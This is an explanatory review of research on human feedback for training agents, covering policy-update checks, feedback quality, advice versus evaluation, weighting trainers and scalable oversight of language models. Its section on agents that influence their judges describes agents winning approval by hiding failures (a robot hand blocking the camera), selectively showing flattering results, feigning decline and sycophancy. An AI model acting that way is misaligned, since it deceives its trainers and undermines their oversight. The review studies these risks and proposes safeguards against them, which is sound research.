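Trainers can adapt sensibly only if they know how their feedback changed the agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid with lava. After each of five rounds, a program chose a new policy that agreed with all the corrections so far. The participants had read that an update could make the agent worse, and most of them saw the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep.

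Harmful updates were common. In a group that had to accept every update, 74 per cent of updates improved the policy on the grid the person had just corrected, but only 65 per cent improved its average performance across 18 grids.

One group always saw the two policies on the grid they had corrected. When an update made the agent worse overall, they chose the better policy only 42.0 per cent of the time. Another group, who saw a grid where the two policies' scores differed most, chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. The first group still rated the demonstrations higher for showing the effect of their feedback, although they could learn little about the agent's performance elsewhere from the grid they had corrected.

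The program used the true scores to find the most revealing grid. A real system that relies on human feedback often wouldn't have these scores. It could instead show situations where the two policies behave most differently, but a large difference in behaviour may not matter to the user.

### Agents that influence their judges

An agent trained for approval can earn more of it by behaving better, by hiding its failures, or by lowering the trainer's expectations. A simulated robot hand, for example, hid its failures by blocking the camera's view. The learning algorithm reinforces all three without distinguishing between them, because each increases the reward.

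The experiment with policy updates indicates how much an agent could gain this way. Suppose an agent can choose which grid to show and receives a reward of 1 whenever the user accepts its latest update. When the update is harmful, showing the corrected grid earns 0.58 on average, while showing the revealing one earns 0.27. When the update is helpful, the choice of grid made little difference overall to whether people recognised the better policy. The agent would therefore learn to show the corrected grid, and users would be pleased with the explanation. These figures measure only the incentive, because the researchers chose the grids and no agent learned to exploit it.

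The agent would not have to show anything false. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* notes that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even if every disclosed fact is true. It also warns about sycophancy, where a system agrees with people instead of correcting them.

A trainer's expectations can also affect how much approval an agent gets. The virtual dog got more praise for its detour after a bad start, so an agent that adds up approval over a whole session might gain by starting badly. Whether it does depends on how people respond to decline. If a trainer gives +2 when the agent improves and −2 when it slips back, the two cancel out. But if the trainer gives only −1 for slipping back, each cycle of decline and recovery adds 1, and the agent gets more approval by repeating the cycle than by staying good. People do tend to give more praise than criticism,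 although that alone does not prove they respond to decline this way.

An agent that adds up human scores over time, like GUIDE's, can gain more by changing the trainer's later judgements than a TAMER agent can. The Tetris experiment shows that an agent can influence its trainer, since trainers gave more feedback when the agent made worse moves. Knox and colleagues had programmed the agent to make those moves, but they point out that an agent could use its actions to reinforce the trainer's behaviour, just as the trainer reinforces the agent's.

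Designers can make this kind of influence harder. They can have a program outside the agent's control choose what trainers see, and they can include some judges who have not watched the agent before, so that it has not had a chance to lower their expectations. An objective score helps where one exists, though in Pong it did not stop people from overrating an agent they had seen after a weaker one. Pref-GUIDE compares behavior within five seconds of play, which leaves little time for a trainer's standards to shift, but these comparisons cannot reveal a failure that the trainer never saw.

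## How good human feedback is, and what improves it

A trainer's feedback can be wrong or late, and a trainer who starts out judging carefully may lose interest after ten minutes. Researchers often call all of this "quality", but six properties are worth separating because a change that improves one can make another worse.

| Property | Meaning | How it can fail in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The judgement or advice is right by some agreed standard | The trainer praises a step into a dead end |
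| Consistency | The same behaviour gets the same judgement each time | The trainer praises a step and later criticises the same one |
| Timing | The judgement reaches the action it concerns | "Bad" arrives after the agent has turned back |
| Amount | There are enough judgements to learn from | The trainer stops after ten attempts |
| Coverage | The judgements include the situations the agent will meet | The trainer knows only one of the routes |
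| Fit | The judgement reflects what the person wants | The trainer praises speed but cares more about avoiding lava |

Studies of human feedback measure its amount more often than its correctness or timing. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people gave feedback to robots. Eight measured how much feedback people gave, two checked whether it was correct, and one looked at its timing. Many other results come from simulated trainers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of methods for learning from preferences, covering 2012 to 2024. Researchers had tested fewer than half of those methods with people other than themselves.

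### Advice and evaluations

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared two kinds of message with 20 students who had no machine learning experience. Each student helped an agent in Mountain Car, a game in which a car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley. The researchers first told the students the best strategy, which is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving.

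Ten students evaluated the agent's last action by agreeing or disagreeing, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. The other ten advised it to accelerate left or right next, and the agent took that action. Each student had about half a second per step to respond and could also do nothing.

The advice was almost twice as accurate as the evaluations. Advisers also responded on more than twice as many steps as evaluators (p = 0.037). They responded on almost twice the share of available steps, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, the exact p-value of another of their results, instead of the usual 0.05.

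Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay explains the difference in accuracy. Knowledge and the number of options don't explain it, because both groups knew the best strategy and chose between two messages. If the best action stays the same for ten steps at a time and every message arrives one step late, a late "left" is still right about 90 per cent of the time. A late "disagree", however, applies to a new action, and an untrained agent picks its actions almost at random. If one of its three actions is right at each step, the late evaluation is correct only 56 per cent of the time, because the old and new actions are both right in 1/9 of cases and both wrong in 4/9.

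The advisers made most of their mistakes in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which supports this explanation. So at least some of the apparent errors were sound judgements that arrived late, and advice would lose much of its advantage in a maze with a turn at every step.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes another experiment in which advice did better than evaluation, taking less training time, producing better agents and giving people a better experience. However, advisers need to know what the agent should do next. In Mountain Car, the researchers had told them, but nobody could give a robot such advice during a backflip.

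### What wrong advice costs

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) used only simulated trainers in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*. An agent that had already learned to wipe a table advised a robot that was learning the same task. The researchers varied how often the trainer gave advice, how often the advice was right and how often the robot followed it.

When the advice was right 75 per cent of the time, the robot did no better than it did without a trainer, and more frequent advice made it slightly worse. When the advice was always right, the robot did much better, even if it obeyed only a quarter of the time. Raising the accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent moved the result from close to having no trainer to close to having a perfect one.

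Cruz and colleagues conclude that the consistency of advice matters more than its frequency. They use "consistency" to mean the share of advice that is right, which this report calls correctness. A trainer who gave the same wrong advice every time would therefore score zero for consistency.

The finding also depends on the task. In the table-wiping task, many wrong actions end the attempt with a penalty. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, any wrong step ends it, and the agent would make no mistakes alone. If the advice is right 75 per cent of the time, an agent that obeys it on five steps finishes 24 per cent of its attempts, and one that obeys it on all 20 finishes 0.3 per cent. In the corridor described earlier, where the agent can undo a wrong step, advice of the same accuracy made the journey much shorter.

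Wrong comparisons can also ruin a reward model. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, had a program compare clips of a simulated robot arm learning to press a button, and reversed some of its answers. An existing method succeeded 16 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the answers were reversed, but only 2.3 per cent of the time when 15 per cent were.

Their remedy is to begin with a rough reward, such as one for moving the hand closer to the button, and to use the comparisons only to learn a correction to it:

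r = r(rough guess) + r(learned correction)

With a hand-written guess, success rose to 98.8 per cent at the lower error rate and 46 per cent at the higher one. The correction is limited in size, so a few wrong comparisons cannot change the reward completely.

People can make mistakes just as often. In the experiment by Kompatscher's group, 11 to 13 per cent of people's preferences disagreed with the task's true reward. But people probably make most of their mistakes when two clips are about equally good, and those mistakes do less harm. The program reversed easy and difficult comparisons equally often, so its results may exaggerate the damage from human error.

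### Gaps in what trainers know

A trainer that performs a task well can still be unable to help an agent in situations the trainer has never encountered. Cruz and colleagues compared simulated trainers that had learned to wipe the table in different ways. A specialist nearly always took the shortest route and had never encountered some situations, while an all-rounder had practised two routes about equally. The specialist earned more reward itself, averaging 0.11 per attempt compared with the all-rounder's −0.004. But robots advised by the all-rounder learned faster and ended with more reward, because it could also help them when they strayed from the shortest route.

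The researchers recommend choosing the trainer whose experience is most evenly spread. But they studied only one trainer of each type in detail, and people can often give sensible advice in situations they have never faced.

Coverage also depends on when real people choose to respond. Bignold's participants responded less often at middle positions and speeds than at the extremes, which the car reaches only after it has learned to build up momentum. The right answer may be more obvious at the extremes, but the agent also needs less help there.

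### Positive bias

The ten students who evaluated the agent in Mountain Car gave positive feedback 66 per cent of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 57 to 100 per cent. The share of praise alone does not measure bias, because it also depends on how often the agent deserves praise. An agent that chooses among three actions at random deserves it about a third of the time, and a trained one much more often. Bignold and colleagues treat anything above 50 per cent as bias, which would be right if the agent deserved praise half the time.

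The students may have been lenient, or they may have responded mostly when the agent did well. Bignold and colleagues favour the second explanation. The difference affects how the agent should interpret feedback. Suppose a lenient trainer praises 95 per cent of good actions and 80 per cent of bad ones, and criticises the rest. Praise then multiplies the odds that an action was good by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Criticism multiplies the odds that it was bad by 0.20/0.05, or 4, so the agent should give criticism much more weight. If the trainer instead stays silent after bad actions, the silence is also informative, but methods such as TAMER don't use it.

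### Less feedback over time

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, who surveyed work from 2010 to 2019, report that people give less feedback as training goes on, and that less of it is positive. They give no figures. They attribute both changes to fatigue and treat the drop in praise as a loss of quality. But trainers can also praise less because they expect more, as seemed to happen with the virtual dog, and in that case they may be judging as carefully as before.

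Trainers can have good reason to give less feedback. TAMER's Tetris trainers, for example, stopped because they saw nothing left to improve. The amount of feedback does not always fall, and in the kitchen game it rose for most of the training.

If fatigue is the cause, making the task more like a game can help. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite studies in which this improved the amount and quality of feedback. The agent can also ask only when it needs an answer, since too many questions make the problem worse. Bignold and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who faced a stream of questions from a learning agent said they began to "turn their brain off".

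### Letting people choose their own scale

People also differ in how they use a rating scale. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people rated clips of a two-jointed robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They could choose how many categories to use, add a new one if a clip was worse than anything they had seen, replay clips, and skip those they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 categories, and some people had a category with only one clip in it.

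A 3 from one person may therefore mean something quite different from a 3 from another. The training method, called R4, uses only the order of one person's ratings. It takes one clip from each category, ranks the clips by the reward model's predictions and compares those ranks with the person's. If the person ranked three clips 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is

((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.67

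Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this number. Random mistakes tend to average out, as long as better clips still get higher ratings on average.

With 100 ratings from each person, the hopping robot earned an average reward of 1,410 using R4, compared with 724 using an older method on the same ratings. The older method is based on the assumption that clips in the same category have similar total rewards. R4 also did better with the robot arm, and nearly as well as it did with simulated ratings. Participants rated their workload 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, so rating clips this way did not seem to tire them much.

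### Error or preference?

Researchers usually judge whether a person's feedback is wrong by comparing it with the task's built-in reward. Kharyal's participants often gave different ratings to clips that had earned about the same reward. Cao and colleagues found a sharper disagreement with the reward when five volunteers compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window. The total reward was shown above each clip, but in some pairs most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues do not say how many pairs or votes this involved.

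There are good reasons to call these judgements errors. The clips were short, so raters may have missed what happened before or after. A movement can look awkward from one angle and still be efficient, and people may prefer movements that resemble their own even when a robot would do better moving differently. Cao's volunteers were also supposed to avoid ties, so they may have chosen on looks alone when they saw little difference. If the robot only needs to open a window, a preference for graceful movement teaches it something irrelevant.

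The built-in reward is only somebody's attempt to describe the goal. The designers of a window-opening task reward the robot for reaching the handle and moving the window, but they don't penalize jerky movements, which could matter a great deal to someone standing beside a real robot. Learning from human judgement is useful because such things are hard to put in a formula. Treating every disagreement with the formula as a human error therefore discards what people could add to it.

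Part of the disagreement in Kharyal's robot arm task comes from the instructions. Raters were told to prefer slow, controlled movements and to value staying near the target over reaching it several times. A rater who followed these instructions might well rate two clips with the same reward differently, and it would make little sense to count that as a mistake.

Researchers could do more to distinguish raters' mistakes from their real preferences. They could show raters the same pair again a week later. A rating given by mistake would often change, while a real preference should stay the same. A shared illusion, as with the robot hand that blocked the camera, would also stay the same. A second camera angle would help there, because it should change the minds of people who had misjudged the scene but not of those who disliked the movement. Researchers could also train one agent on the built-in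 reward and another on the ratings, then ask the raters which agent they prefer.

Neither study reports such a test. Both measured the trained agents by the built-in reward or by whether they completed the task, so an agent that had learned its raters' preferences perfectly could still have scored badly. For now, it is safer to describe such figures as disagreement with the task reward than as human error.

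### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

The virtual-reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues used people's own sense of safety as the standard. In a virtual workshop, 44 people recruited within the researchers' institute sorted the contents of crates by colour for up to 15 minutes. A humanoid robot brought the crates and took them away, sometimes crossing paths with two other robots. Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or down.

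Twenty-one of them saw the question after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, while the other 23 opened it whenever they liked. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. The last row of the table shows how much the odds of a thumbs up rose for each extra point on the normalised safety score, calculated from the average estimates in the paper's appendix.

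| | System asked | Person chose when |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Positive answers | 93% | 78% |
| Odds of a thumbs up, per point of perceived safety | × 1.07 | × 2.9 |

The system's questions produced 76 per cent more answers, with no clear difference in mental workload or in the time each answer took. But these answers were almost unrelated to how safe people had felt, while volunteered answers did reflect it. The effect of perceived safety on the odds was about 2.7 times as large for volunteered answers, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.1 to 6.7 times.

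Coroiu and colleagues also calculated how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each answer. When the system asked for feedback, people gave slightly fewer positive answers after a greater threat to the person, but the threat made almost no difference when they chose the moment themselves. These estimates do not support the paper's description of volunteered feedback as more sensitive to safety violations, and neither is clear enough to rule out chance.

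The design may have encouraged positive answers. People got the question just after the robot completed a delivery, when they had a reason to be pleased with it. The robot also stopped whenever it came within a metre of anyone, so its distance was always literally "sufficient". A fairer test would ask people at random moments how comfortable they felt.

People answered the safety questionnaire only once, at the end, so the result shows that people who felt less safe overall volunteered more criticism, but not that they criticised the right moments. The robot followed a built-in navigation program and did not learn from the feedback, so it is still unknown whether volunteered feedback would train a better robot. The researchers also left out of the analysis four more people who gave no feedback, and a robot that relied on volunteered feedback would learn nothing from such people.

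Asking for feedback on a fixed schedule is also crude, because a program can instead ask only when there is a reason to. UniIntervene, for example, acts when progress stalls, and it reduced the time people had to spend at the controls.

The two approaches detect different problems. A stall in learning shows that the agent is stuck, which a person busy with other work might not notice. But a robot that passes too close to someone may be making excellent progress, so no measure of its learning would prompt it to ask for feedback. A sensible design would therefore have the agent ask when its learning stalls and let people object at any time, though none of these experiments tested that combination.

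### Pooling several judges

If one person's judgements are unreliable, a group can vote. Suppose three people judge whether an action was good, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time, and would be right 92 per cent of the time with eleven such judges.

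If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing. Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose the camera angle misleads everyone in 20 per cent of clips, and each judge is right 87.5 per cent of the time in the others, which still makes each judge right 70 per cent of the time overall. A vote of three is then right 76.6 per cent of the time. More judges cannot raise this above 80 per cent, so adding a second camera would help more than adding judges.

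Voting also helped when the feedback came from the 50 real trainers in Pref-GUIDE. They had watched different sessions, so they probably shared fewer accidental mistakes than people who all see the same misleading clip. They could still have misunderstood the game in the same way.

### Estimating each trainer's reliability

A simple vote gives a careless judge as much influence as a careful one. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, weight each trainer by an estimate of C, the probability that the trainer's feedback is right. In the simplest case, with two possible actions, the weight of one judgement is

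w = ln(C / (1 − C))

A trainer who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.4, so one 90 per cent trainer outweighs two 60 per cent trainers. A trainer who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is right only 20 per cent of the time has a weight of −1.4, so the program treats that trainer's praise as criticism.

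C is not known in advance, so the program estimates it for each trainer by comparing their feedback with what the agent has learned from the game's own reward. If an action has worked well for the agent but a trainer keeps calling it wrong, the estimate for that trainer falls. The program then uses the new estimates to combine everyone's feedback, which helps the agent learn and improves the next estimates.

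Yamagata and colleagues tested an agent that estimates how often each trainer is right, using eight simulated trainers in a small version of Pac-Man. The trainers commented on 20 per cent of the steps and were right between 20 and 90 per cent of the time. The agent's estimates settled close to the true values. It learned faster than an agent without trainers and one that assumed every trainer was right 80 per cent of the time. A single trainer who was right 20 per cent of the time was about as useful to the agent as a single trainer who was right 80 per cent of the time.

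Real people's reliability is harder to express as one number, because someone may judge navigation well and grasping badly, or become less careful when tired. Yamagata and colleagues list reliability that varies between situations as a subject for later work.

The more serious difficulty is that this method treats the game's reward as evidence of the truth. If the reward favoured clumsier clips, a volunteer who always preferred the less clumsy one would appear to be usually wrong. The program would then reverse the volunteer's judgements and teach the robot to be clumsier. A system could instead estimate reliability from agreement between trainers, but it would then penalise anyone with unusual preferences. A negative weight is therefore best treated as a reason to talk to the trainer. Yamagata and colleagues similarly suggest that low reliability may mean the designers should review the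 reward.

### When the agent is better than its judges

People can train an agent that outperforms them if they can still recognise a good result, as Deep TAMER's trainers could in Bowling. A good result is much harder to recognise in a large piece of software if the trainer cannot program. Combining several people's judgements does not solve this, because people who lack the same knowledge tend to make the same mistakes. Even if their mistakes are independent, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is usually wrong. For example, if three judges are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 35 per cent of the time.

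Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, ask non-experts to say what they want rather than to judge the finished work. Their system helps a non-expert write a requirements document for the programmers of a website. It divides the job into a tree of small decisions and asks questions that the person can answer by choosing or ranking options, or by saying "don't care" or "don't know". After each group of questions, the system summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree.

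In the main tests, a language model played the human non-expert and answered according to a hidden requirements document based on a real website. Another model then checked how many of the hidden requirements appeared in the new document. The table shows the averages for 37 websites.

| Model that wrote the document | No questions | Free conversation | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
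| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the question tree improved results by up to 54 per cent. That figure compares it with free conversation for Gemini, where free conversation did worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the question tree improved Gemini's results by 19 per cent and Claude's by only about two percentage points.

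For the test with a real user, Zhou and colleagues hired one non-expert to work through ten cases with GPT-5. The documents came closer to the target as this person answered more questions. But the researchers had supplied the requirements, so the test did not cover people who have yet to work out what they want. The researchers also do not report how the same person did with free conversation.

They also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, again with simulated users. The model's reward fell whenever a user answered "don't care", an answer that requires no expertise. With GPT-5 writing the documents, this training raised the average score from 61.6 to 62.9 per cent. Adding a reward for how well the answers and the document matched the hidden requirements raised the score to 65.9 per cent. A non-expert's reactions can therefore improve the questions a little, at least in simulation.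 But a model trained only to avoid "don't care" could learn to ask about things people enjoy deciding, such as colours, and neglect dull questions, such as those about data security.

Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding may also spread, because later questions depend on earlier answers. They do not intend the method for safety-critical work. It helps people say what they want before a model begins, but someone still has to check that the finished website does what they wanted. A user who answered "don't know" to a question about security is unlikely to notice if the model got the security wrong.
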